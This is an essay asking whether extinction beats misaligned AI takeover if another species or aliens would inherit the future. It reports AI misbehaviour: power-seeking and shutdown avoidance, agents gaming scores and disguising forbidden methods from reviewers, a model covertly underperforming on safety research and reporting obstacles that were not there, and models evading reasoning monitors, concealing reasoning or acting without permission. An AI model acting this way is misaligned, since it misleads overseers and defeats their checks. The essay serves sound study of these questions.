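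A comment on the online essay *Concepts of existential catastrophe* takes a position near the optimistic extreme. The commenter assumed that after a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs, another intelligent species would take 132 million years to evolve on average, and that a billion years would be available. On these assumptions, there is a 0.05% chance that none evolves, and the average number that evolve is between seven and eight. He also expected them to be roughly as good as humans, and concluded that human extinction would be very unlikely to count as an existential catastrophe unless advanced AI caused it.

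The estimate of the waiting time is based only on humanity's case. Even if it is right, extinction would return Earth to something like humanity's present position, with superhuman AI still to be built, which is reassuring only to someone who is fairly content with that position.

Successive species may not have equal chances of success either. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* argues that, for human survivors, the chance of recovering from one disaster is the wrong thing to estimate, because a civilisation might go through many disasters and recoveries before reaching a good outcome, perhaps with less energy available each time. If each later species similarly found it harder to reach advanced technology, multiplying equal chances would overstate r.

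### A rough attempt to put risk on both sides

In a comment on Harling's article, one reader described a quick model that did give later species a risk of their own. It started from Ord's estimate of a 16% existential risk to humanity over the next hundred years. It assumed that if humanity failed, new moral agents would evolve about every 500 million years and face the same 16% risk when they reached a similar stage. It also assumed that most of the future's value lies more than 0.8 to 1.2 billion years away, so a late start would lose only part of it. The model reduced the 16% to between 9.8% and 12%.

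The model's author spent a couple of minutes on it and said that nobody should take the figures or the approach at all seriously. The faults he listed included the assumptions that a new species would take as long to evolve from now as humans took from the first neuron, and that none of the catastrophes in Ord's total would make later evolution less likely.

The second assumption fails for AI. For example, if 10 of the 16 percentage points came from misaligned takeover, only the other 6 would qualify for a discount, and the total couldn't fall below 10%. Reducing those 6 points by the same proportion as in the reader's model would give a total of about 14%. The model also implies an optimistic value for m. It gives the successor a 16% chance of existential catastrophe from all causes, so the successor's chance of losing control of its AI can't be much more than 16%. If that chance were nearer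 90%, the discount would be small.

### If aliens would use the same galaxies

So far this comparison has assumed that a universe without a successor is worth nothing. If alien civilisations would eventually settle the same galaxies, it might be worth a good deal. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Maxime Riché split this possibility into two hypotheses. The first, "Civ-Saturation", is that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them. The second, "Civ-Similarity", is that a human civilisation would do about as much good with a given quantity of resources as the others would. If both are true, preventing extinction matters much less than it seems to, and ensuring that any civilisation humanity sends into space is aligned matters relatively more.

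In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché then quantified the first hypothesis. Riché's best guess was that other civilisations would take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used, and a more conservative estimate was 64%. Both figures assume a form of evidential decision theory, on which a person's choice matters partly as evidence of what others like them will choose. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of that person, all making the same choice. Up to a point, there are more copies where civilisations are more common, so Riché gives extra weight to worlds with many civilisations.

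Under causal decision theory, only the effects a choice causes count. The worlds where humanity is alone then matter most, because humanity has the most to gain in them, and Riché finds the first hypothesis mostly incorrect. The 84% is therefore an average over possible worlds, weighted by how much a decision matters in each, and not the probability that aliens exist.

Someone who accepts the 84% can roughly account for it by treating aliens as substitute successors. When no later species on Earth builds superhuman AI, aliens recover 84% of the resources, so the effective r rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.84, or about 0.90. If aliens are as good as a successor and just as likely to lose control of their AI, extinction's advantage with u at zero is about 0.41 when m is 0.1 and 0.045 when m is 0.9. Including aliens more than doubles the advantage at either value of m, but it remains small if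 nearly every civilisation loses control of its AI.

One reply to Riché in the 2025 symposium accepted the first hypothesis as plausible, provided there are other agents in the part of the universe humanity could affect. It rejected the second, arguing that people have some control over what humans do in the future and none over what aliens do, and that the best futures might be far better than middling ones. Riché answered that the second hypothesis concerns the average value of each civilisation's future, and that nobody knows enough about how human ancestry affects that average to say it differs much between humans and aliens.

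The reply has some force if the choice is between extinction and a future that humans still control. It is much weaker if the choice is between extinction and takeover, because humans lose control in both. Only the point about middling futures still applies there. If nearly all value lies in rare, excellent outcomes that somebody has to aim at, a typical alien future could be worth very little by human standards, so aliens would add little value to the extinction scenario.

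Riché also rejected the idea that releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting another civilisation take over. An alien civilisation might align its AI with good values, but Riché expects a misaligned AI's future to be strongly negative. If u is negative, extinction is better than AI takeover even if there are no aliens.

Estimates of what aliens would contribute vary widely. *Not all x risk is the same* guesses that they would take 50 billion years to appear and would be a fifth as valuable as humans, which would recover only about 10% of the lost value. Riché's introductory essay quotes a 2023 exchange in which MacAskill said one could reasonably put the chance of aliens settling the same solar systems as humanity at 90%. Ord replied that humanity is more likely to be alone in the region it could affect, though he thought the alternative plausible enough to analyse. If humanity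 is alone there, no aliens would take its place, and the comparison again depends on what evolves on Earth.

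## Technical difficulties that any builder would face

Some causes of alignment failure would affect any civilisation that builds superhuman AI (shared causes), while others depend on something particular to humans, such as their biology, institutions, history or choice of technology (local causes). Most of the usual arguments that alignment is hard rely on an assumption about whoever builds the AI, although they barely mention people and so seem to describe shared causes. These arguments apply to another species only if the assumption is true of that species too.

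### Intelligence, goals and power

Turner (2022) argued in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that a very intelligent system may well work out what its makers want and still not do it, unless its objective gives it a reason to, though people often expect otherwise. In an example Turner took from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a system whose only objective is to prove a mathematical conjecture might turn the whole planet into computers, because more computing power raises its chance of success. It could correctly predict that people would object, but it would use that prediction only to plan around them.

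This argument applies to any builder. An AI built by the descendants of crows, for example, could understand them perfectly and still cover their nesting grounds with computers.

An aligned AI pursues its makers' intentions, so alignment would be no easier even if, as some philosophers think, any sufficiently clever mind would discover moral truths and act on them. A successor might lose control to an AI that had discovered the true morality and concluded that its makers' plans were wrong. That would raise u, the value of a misaligned AI's future, but it wouldn't lower m.

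A more practical reply is that the training that makes an AI competent also shapes its goals, so competence and good goals could go together in practice even if they don't have to. The argument shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring good goals, but not how hard it is to add them.

Systems with very different goals might still behave alike in some ways. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most of them would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, and Turner proved a version of it. He modelled an AI's situation as a Markov decision process, in which each action the AI takes leads to a new state of the world, and each state earns some reward. He found that "in a range of reasonable situations", for most reward functions, it is optimal for the AI to keep its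 options open and stay running.

Suppose that switching the AI off leads to one final state, while staying on lets it choose between ten others. Of all the ways to assign eleven different rewards to these eleven states, only one eleventh give the switched-off state the highest reward. In the rest, the AI does best by staying on.

The result depends on the environment having this kind of symmetry, in which staying on leads to more outcomes than shutting down, including counterparts of those that shutting down allows. It also depends on the AI picking the best available action. Turner relaxed the second condition by extending the theorems to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, which aim at different outcomes when their settings change. Useful training processes are often retargetable. He also showed that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount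 of power at stake.

None of these conditions concerns the makers' species. But "most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, and developers don't choose one at random. In the small example, a builder could put the highest reward on the switched-off state and get a useless but harmless machine that turned itself off. If training reliably produced one of the rarer goals compatible with obeying a shutdown command, it wouldn't matter how many other goals were possible. So the theorems show why it would be dangerous to give a machine the wrong goal, but they don't establish how reliably a builder can give it the right one.

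Turner also developed a partial remedy, attainable utility preservation, that doesn't require builders to specify an AI's goals perfectly. It rewards the AI for finishing its task and penalises it for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. In simple grid worlds it produced cautious behaviour even when the other goals were random, and it also worked in more complex simulations. Turner did not claim that it would reliably stop a powerful AI from seeking power. But a remedy like this uses no facts about humans either, so if one works, another species could find it too.

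### Imperfect measures

Every builder needs some way to score what its AI does, and the score will leave out part of what the builder cares about. Turner cites game-playing systems that exploited such gaps. One deliberately died before reaching a level where points were at first harder to score. Another was rewarded by a model trained to predict what people wanted, and it learned to earn that reward by hitting a Pong ball back and forth forever.

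Even an unbiased measure tends to overstate the value of the options that score best on it. Suppose that an option's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variance. On average, an option that scores 4 is then worth only 2, and the other 2 points are error. More generally, if true value has variance V and the error has variance E, an option with score s is worth sV/(V + E) on average.

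This is disappointing but not dangerous, since an option with a higher score is still better on average. It becomes dangerous when errors can be much larger than real differences in value. In an invented example, true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the measure is exact except that one option in ten thousand has a flaw that adds 10 to its score. A search through a hundred options will probably include no flawed ones, and the winner will be worth about 2.5. A search through ten thousand will probably include at least one. If it includes exactly one, that option will win, and it will be worth zero on average. A search through a million will include about a hundred flawed options, and the best of them will win. It will be worth about 2.5, although the best option available is worth almost 5. The search through a million therefore does no better than the search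 through a hundred, and it would do damage if the flaw also tended to make options harmful.

This argument assumes that the builder can't measure exactly what it wants, and that its AI can search through more options than the builder can check. The second assumption holds for any builder with an AI far more capable than itself. How well the first holds may vary a little between species. Animals with simpler desires might describe them more completely, though any animal complicated enough to build computers probably wants many things.

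Builders can guard against the errors in any one measure by using several whose errors differ. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found some support for this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents train small language models to do better on three to five tests of the same fault at once. The models also improved on a test the agents had never seen, but when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

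Builders can also correct a measure after they see how a system exploits it. This works well as long as the mistakes are reversible. Turner gives the example of a factory robot whose designers fix its objective after it has broken some expensive equipment. The fix improves the next shift but doesn't repair the equipment. A superhuman AI might take away its builders' ability to correct it.

### What training leaves open

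Because many different goals fit the same training data, a trained AI might learn to want power for itself. Turner imagines agents that learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions with other AIs, because doing so improved their performance on the training tasks. They would score well throughout training but, once they were powerful enough, pursue goals their makers never intended. More data narrows the range of goals, but makers can't safely include the most important situation, where the AI has a real opportunity to take over.

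People who worry about alignment often point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured brains that led to more descendants, but the resulting animals wanted food, sex and friendship, and once they understood enough they invented contraception. Cannell draws the opposite lesson in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He counts copies of genes, and by that measure humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical species of great ape. Few people consciously try to maximise their descendants, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the outcome was a huge success. He argues that the counterpart of an AI catastrophe would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, and nobody has found ruins left by such a species.

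Critics object to Cannell's measure. Within a species, selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the total population grows. One critic imagined a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. The gene would spread to everyone even if it drove the species extinct. If success means spreading one's genes relative to rivals, people who could have many children and choose to have few are a failure of alignment. The critic also complained that Cannell had chosen his standard after seeing the result, which makes any search process look successful. Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure.

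This part of the dispute is hard to settle because natural selection has no intentions for brains to follow or violate. It matters more for a successor that natural selection could fail repeatedly and still continue. Animals whose brains led them towards predators or away from mates left few descendants, but others of their kind carried on. A civilisation that has lost control of a superhuman AI can't discard it and build on a better one.

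Also, only a species whose brains have kept it reproducing can discuss the question. Cannell concedes that this biases the evidence, and relies on the absence of ruins, which the bias wouldn't hide. But if technological intelligence very rarely evolves, there would be no ruins either way. Philosophers in a successor civilisation could make the same argument whatever their prospects of aligning AI.

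His argument has some force. Evolution, a crude process that rewarded only results, produced animals that mostly kept doing what it rewarded, even after a large jump in their abilities. That is some evidence that trained goals can persist when a system becomes much more intelligent, and it applies equally to any species that builds AI by training it.

### Checking work that the makers can't follow

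If an AI is more capable than its makers, they will be unable to judge some of its work. This difficulty depends on the gap in ability between the AI and whoever is checking its work, so another species would face it as well.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why this is especially troublesome for alignment. Mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is correct, but there is no such clear test of whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI is safe, and people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, despite a lack of evidence, until new experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Physics could recover from the mistake because nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

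The most hopeful reply is that AI could help the makers with the checking. They could increase AI capabilities in small steps and have each model help align the next. If every step is small enough, the current model should be able to do the work the next one needs, and the chain could eventually reach systems far more capable than any the makers could have aligned directly.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work, even if none of the AI systems doing the research tries to sabotage it. Developers train these systems to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors are likely to be the ones reviewers miss. The systems may also make mistakes no human would think to look for, or rely on arguments no human can follow.

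Large amounts of research done by AI systems can also be weaker evidence than they appear, because systems with the same training tend to share blind spots. Suppose that each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous goal. If the chances are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption that makes them miss the goal, the risk that all ten miss it is more than eight thousand times higher.

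The builders' own biases also matter. Human reviewers share habits of thought that another species might lack, though it would presumably have some of its own. A species less inclined than humans to trust a confident, well-written report would have an advantage.

There are also ways to make checking easier. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it. Makers can break a hard judgement into smaller ones, or have two AIs argue opposite sides so that a judge only has to examine the point where they disagree. Bowkis and colleagues count such methods among the leading candidates. They object that existing versions assume a person can judge each small question correctly, and that these versions don't handle uncertain and correlated answers well. Both problems are unsolved, but nobody has shown that they are impossible to solve.

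### No second attempt

Engineers usually learn by building something, watching it fail and improving it. Turner observes that people made cars first and seatbelts later, and although people died because of the delay, humanity survived. After a takeover by a misaligned AI, nobody could correct the mistake. This argument assumes only that the AI is powerful enough to prevent another attempt and that the builders have no second civilisation to fall back on. Both would be true of nearly any successor to humanity.

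Developers see weaker systems lie or exceed their instructions, and can practise on them while mistakes still do little damage. However, Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models that are weaker than humans, and that the solutions may stop working on stronger ones. Good behaviour from an AI that has no chance of taking over also doesn't show how it would behave if it had one.

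How much builders can learn from harmless failures depends on how suddenly new abilities appear. If abilities grow gradually, the last harmless failures should resemble the first disastrous one fairly closely. If they arrive in jumps, much of what a builder learned from earlier systems may not apply to later ones. The pattern could depend on how the AI is built, so even the lack of a second attempt might be a worse problem for some builders than for others.

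### Would another species build AI by training it?

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI mostly relies on a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than designing abilities from scratch. That process is training a system to predict a very large body of data. He measures progress by perplexity, which is lower when the system predicts the next piece of text better. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he expects better prediction to lead to entirely new abilities, and smaller improvements to produce larger leaps in intelligence as perplexity approaches its unknown minimum. If he is right, people who build AI this way get abilities they didn't design, and may get them suddenly.

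There is a good case that any technological species would end up building AI by training it. Training requires data, computing power and a rule for adjusting the system when it makes mistakes, but not a theory of intelligence. A civilisation with computers would have the first two for other reasons. For decades, many human researchers tried the main alternative, writing intelligence down as logical rules, but as computers became faster, learned systems overtook hand-written ones in translation, speech recognition and eventually chess. Brains also learn, so every successor would have a working example of a learning system in its own brain.

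On the other hand, technologies often depend on accidents. The graphics chips that made large neural networks practical were developed for video games, and the training text came from billions of people who had put their writing online for other reasons. A species that communicated mainly by scent, or that never connected its computers into a public network, might have far less to train on. If it also became good at scanning brains before it had cheap chips, it could build AI by emulating brains instead and have little reason to switch later.

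The first case seems stronger. A different history could delay large-scale learning by centuries, but if it is by far the cheapest way to build very capable systems, somebody would probably discover it. But m depends on which method first produces superhuman AI, and a historical accident could determine that.

A successor that copied its members' minds into computers would start with AI that already had familiar goals, so it wouldn't need to specify them or hope that training produced them. It would still have to keep those goals from drifting. If it built AI from designed logic instead, it could read the AI's goals directly, which would largely remove the problem of many goals fitting the same data, but it would have to write down everything that mattered to it. Minsky's theorem-prover, for example, is dangerous because it does exactly what its makers wrote, and they left out other things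 they cared about.

A successor might also breed animals for intelligence, perhaps including its own members. This would be slow, and breeders could correct mistakes over many generations, as people have done with dogs. An unusually clever animal isn't an AI system, so losing control to one wouldn't count as a takeover by misaligned AI. But such an animal might well build AI itself. Its greater intelligence could help it solve alignment, but could also lead it to build dangerous systems sooner, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

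### Builders who think as fast as their AI

Breeding could also take place inside a computer. An alignment researcher imagined an extreme version in 2018, while asking which unaligned AIs might deserve to inherit the universe. Someone would simulate Earth, restarting the simulation as often as necessary, until evolution produced a civilisation. Just before the civilisation reached humanity's level, they would show it the real world and hand over control. He called the plan implausible and was mainly interested in whether the simulated people would make good heirs.

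He also expected them to face an easier alignment problem than humans do. Because they would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than biological brains, they wouldn't think much more slowly than an AI they built.

An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its makers would do almost three years of thinking in one of their days. Turner mentions possible speed advantages of up to a million times, which would raise that to more than 2,700 years. Even if the makers checked on such a system every few hours, it would do centuries of thinking between checks. If they ran at the same speed as the AI, they could read its plans before it carried them out and respond when something went wrong.

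Speed wouldn't solve everything. Fast makers could still measure the wrong thing, and an AI that was no faster could still outwit them, just as a good chess player beats a bad one given the same time. Physical experiments would also seem very slow to them. But the example shows that the same AI can be more or less dangerous depending on who built it.

A biological successor wouldn't get much of this benefit. Vertebrate nerve cells fire at most hundreds of times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times a second, and the descendants of crows or raccoons would have roughly the same nerve cells as humans. They could close the gap only by copying their minds into computers before they built any other kind of superhuman AI. This is the clearest way a different order of inventions could give a successor better odds than humanity.

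### How hard alignment is proving in practice

The best recent evidence that alignment problems are fixable comes from automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8. These agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests, with five agents spending up to 48 hours on each failure. An agent proposed a method, used it to train a small language model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

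For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the automated researchers, because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results.

Chen and colleagues also ran an early test of something close to the plan of small steps. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the improved version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

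These results are evidence against the idea that alignment failures are too mysterious to repair. But the agents could only repair failures that somebody already knew how to measure, and their progress was quick partly because a training run took half an hour on one chip. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures would leave the agents with nothing to improve, and that failures which appear only over days of work would take much longer to study. They worry that alignment may keep improving but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That would be a problem for any species that trained its AI.

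The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, for example by rerunning an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, or by disguising a forbidden method so that an automated reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported method, but they are small examples of the trouble with imperfect measures, and they occurred in work meant to improve alignment.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, which roughly imitates the position that makers of superhuman AI would be in. It also reports that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether alignment can keep up now that models help build their own successors, and these two findings suggest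 opposite answers.

Using AI to help with safety research has already gone wrong at OpenAI. Its staff noticed that on safety work, GPT-6 Astra, then its leading model, would abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. According to OpenAI's findings, quoted in thezvi's post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks appeared to be safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented matching tasks as capabilities work. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

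Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that this was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. Other researchers suspected that training against harmful requests had made it reluctant to do anything that resembled one, and safety researchers often have to write things that look harmful. If so, the tendency to refuse certain requests is specific to how humans train chatbots. But its spread to work that nobody meant it to cover is an example of the general problem with training, and could happen to any builder who used it.

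Newer models haven't been steadily better or worse aligned than older ones. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). It was less aligned in these ways even though it was better at completing difficult tasks without help.

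The cancellation is mildly encouraging, because the developer found the problem in testing, while it could still put the model aside. Good test results are harder to interpret than bad ones, since a model may behave well because it recognises the test. OpenAI judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. It also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers told them to. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes the company as saying that if Astra underperformed covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI therefore treats the model's underlying alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

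We can infer less about a successor from that weakness. This kind of monitoring is possible only because current models work through hard problems in language that people can read. The makers of a different kind of AI might have no such opportunity, or a much better one. Any builder, though, would have to infer what a system would do from how it behaves in tests, unless they could read its goals directly.

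Developers don't claim to have solved the problem. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports OpenAI's view that the industry hasn't solved its problems well enough to keep responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI better. Two days later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported similar fears among the companies' staff. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* gives more details, which came from over two dozen sources whose accounts outsiders can't easily check. Some described internal models that had concealed how they reached their answers, and tests in which staff had found it difficult or even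 impossible to control the systems.

In 2022, before any of these models existed, Turner put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. This estimate can't be used directly as a value for m, because it combines the difficulty of the problem with a guess about how much time and care humans will give it. Another species might give it more.

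## Whether a successor would compete and take the same risks

How much time and care another species gave to alignment would depend partly on whether its builders were racing each other. A builder with no rivals could test for ten more years and lose only that time, but one with a rival close behind could lose everything it hoped to gain by finishing first. If humans lose control of superhuman AI, haste will probably be one of the reasons. That cause would be shared with other species if rivalry comes from the way evolution works or from how much superhuman AI is worth, and local to humans if it comes from human temperament, borders and companies.

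### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the problem with a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

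Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up on average. Or the runner-up can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking is better for the runner-up if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race is Δ/e, capped at 1.

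With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, for example, the leader's safety is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.3, safety rises to about 0.67. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take full precautions. If no team has a lead, safety is zero even if the teams dislike each other only slightly.

All the teams do badly as a result. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in the same model. With two teams, an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, each team's expected payoff is about 0.25, compared with 0.6 if both took full precautions.

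Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.3 | 0% | 49% | 27% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
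| 5 teams, e = 0.3 | 33% | 62% | 51% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. They were surprised to find that ignorance lowers it, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks with safety than one that doesn't know where it stands. This doesn't make secrecy a good policy. They note that it can undermine the trust teams need to agree on something safer than a race.

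The model also includes the range of capabilities, which determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If skill matters much more, teams gain little by cutting corners and the race is safer. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines this balance, so a successor that built the same kind of AI would face a similar one. But the number of teams, their enmity and their knowledge of each other could be different.

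Enmity, the amount a team loses if another team wins, depends on what the technology lets the winner do as well as on how the teams feel about each other. If the first superhuman AI gave its owners permanent control of the planet, enmity might be high even in a friendly species.

The model also assumes that full precautions always work, which nobody knows to be true. Suppose instead that they work with probability q, and that a civilisation's chance of keeping control is q times its safety level. With two well-informed teams and an enmity of 0.8, average safety is about 0.41. If q is 0.5, the chance of a takeover, m, is then about 79%, compared with 50% for a civilisation with a single unhurried team. If q is only 0.05, the figures are 98% and 95%. So not racing would improve a species' odds a lot if alignment is moderately hard, but only slightly if it is nearly impossible.

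### Whether a shared danger stops the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers an explanation for why teams would race towards something that might destroy all of them. If a country expects its rival to build dangerous AI anyway, it faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so only the advantage of being first affects its decision.

This holds only if the country's choice doesn't affect its rival's. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. They also argue that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look. They therefore reject the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

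*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Its model assigns a safety level of 0.85 to racing and 1 to a moratorium. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W corresponds to enmity.

In a simplified version, suppose two countries are evenly matched, and winning is worth 1 to each while losing is worth 1 − W. Any racing brings a 15% chance of a disaster that is worth nothing to either, and a country that races alone is otherwise certain to win. If both hold back, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that races alone can expect 0.85, so it does better to hold back if W is less than 0.3. But if the other country is already racing, joining in is always better, because the 15% risk is there in any case. When W is small, racing and restraint are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends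 on what each side expects the other to do. A species whose members could show convincingly that they were keeping a promise would find it easier to hold back.

Whether competitors race also depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), model two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while the level of capability that is safe rises at its own steady rate. If the hazard of exceeding that level is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start with equal capabilities can't sustain a permanent agreement to go no faster than safety allows. This can happen even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI development at full speed. A higher hazard rules out perpetual racing, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a survey of these models, but firms find it harder to pace themselves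 if they can hide their capabilities.

The firms in a model know the hazard, but a real civilisation would have to estimate it, so an optimistic species might race towards a danger that would have stopped a more anxious one. A successor might also have better information than humans do, for example if it found warnings humanity had left.

Experiments suggest that the incentives don't fully determine how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants' appetite for risk alone could not explain the results.

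*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put leading language models into a race game lasting nine rounds on average. Choosing "Unsafe" always earned a company more that round but raised its chance of losing everything at the end. The models followed more extreme strategies than humans, whose play was more varied, even though the models learn from human writing. That training also makes them a poor stand-in for a successor species such as intelligent raccoons.

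These games also leave out the worst feature of the real problem, which is that in a misaligned takeover the careful companies would lose control along with the careless one. In the game, a company that had a disaster lost only its own winnings. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of the race, likewise limits the loss to the company that took the risk in its basic version. Caution would therefore protect a company much less in a real race than it does in the game.

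### Why rivalry would probably return

A successor would be a product of natural selection, which favours animals that outcompete others. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think it plausible that intelligent aliens would share some human vices for this reason, including selfishness and a hunger for power. Altruism also evolves, but only under particular conditions. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that other intelligent species might be at least as aggressive as humans.

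Competition between societies can have similar effects even if their members are peaceful. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen farming for humanity. But farmland fed more people, and the larger farming societies tended to win fights over land, so after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

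This needed separate groups, limited land and a practice that made some groups stronger, none of which is especially human. A successor would presumably meet these conditions, perhaps many times, before it built a computer.

The typical character of a species may matter less than the character of its most reckless group capable of building superhuman AI, unless the others can restrain that group. Suppose a planet has 100 societies, and 95 of them would take a century to build superhuman AI carefully, while the other five would cut corners and finish in fifty years. If the others didn't stop them, one of those five would build the AI that decides the planet's future.

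Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a general reason to doubt that they could. It describes a "semi-anarchic default condition" in which states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems. People also have a wide variety of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

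Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation gets far enough out of this condition. He illustrates it by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that a ban on research would have failed because somebody would eventually have worked out the secret or leaked it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

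Bostrom's hypothesis is weaker than a prediction of AI takeover because he counts the death of 15% of the population as devastation, and a civilisation could recover from that. The hypothesis also applies only while a civilisation remains in a default condition, which it might escape.

Still, much of the condition would probably apply to a successor. Strong policing and global government are difficult to build, so any species would start without them. A successor is less certain to have the same range of motives, since Bostrom defines that range as "recognizably human". However, an AI race only requires builders who want to win and think their rivals want the same, even if none of them wants to destroy the world.

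In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also gives a reason to think that a successor would be no wiser than humans. He suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*), and that they filled this niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it.

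The same would probably happen again. Once a species is just clever enough to accumulate technology, its culture can go from farms to computers in perhaps ten thousand years, which gives evolution little time to make the species any cleverer before it builds AI. The members of a successor civilisation would therefore start out about as intelligent as humans were, with no obvious reason to have more foresight.

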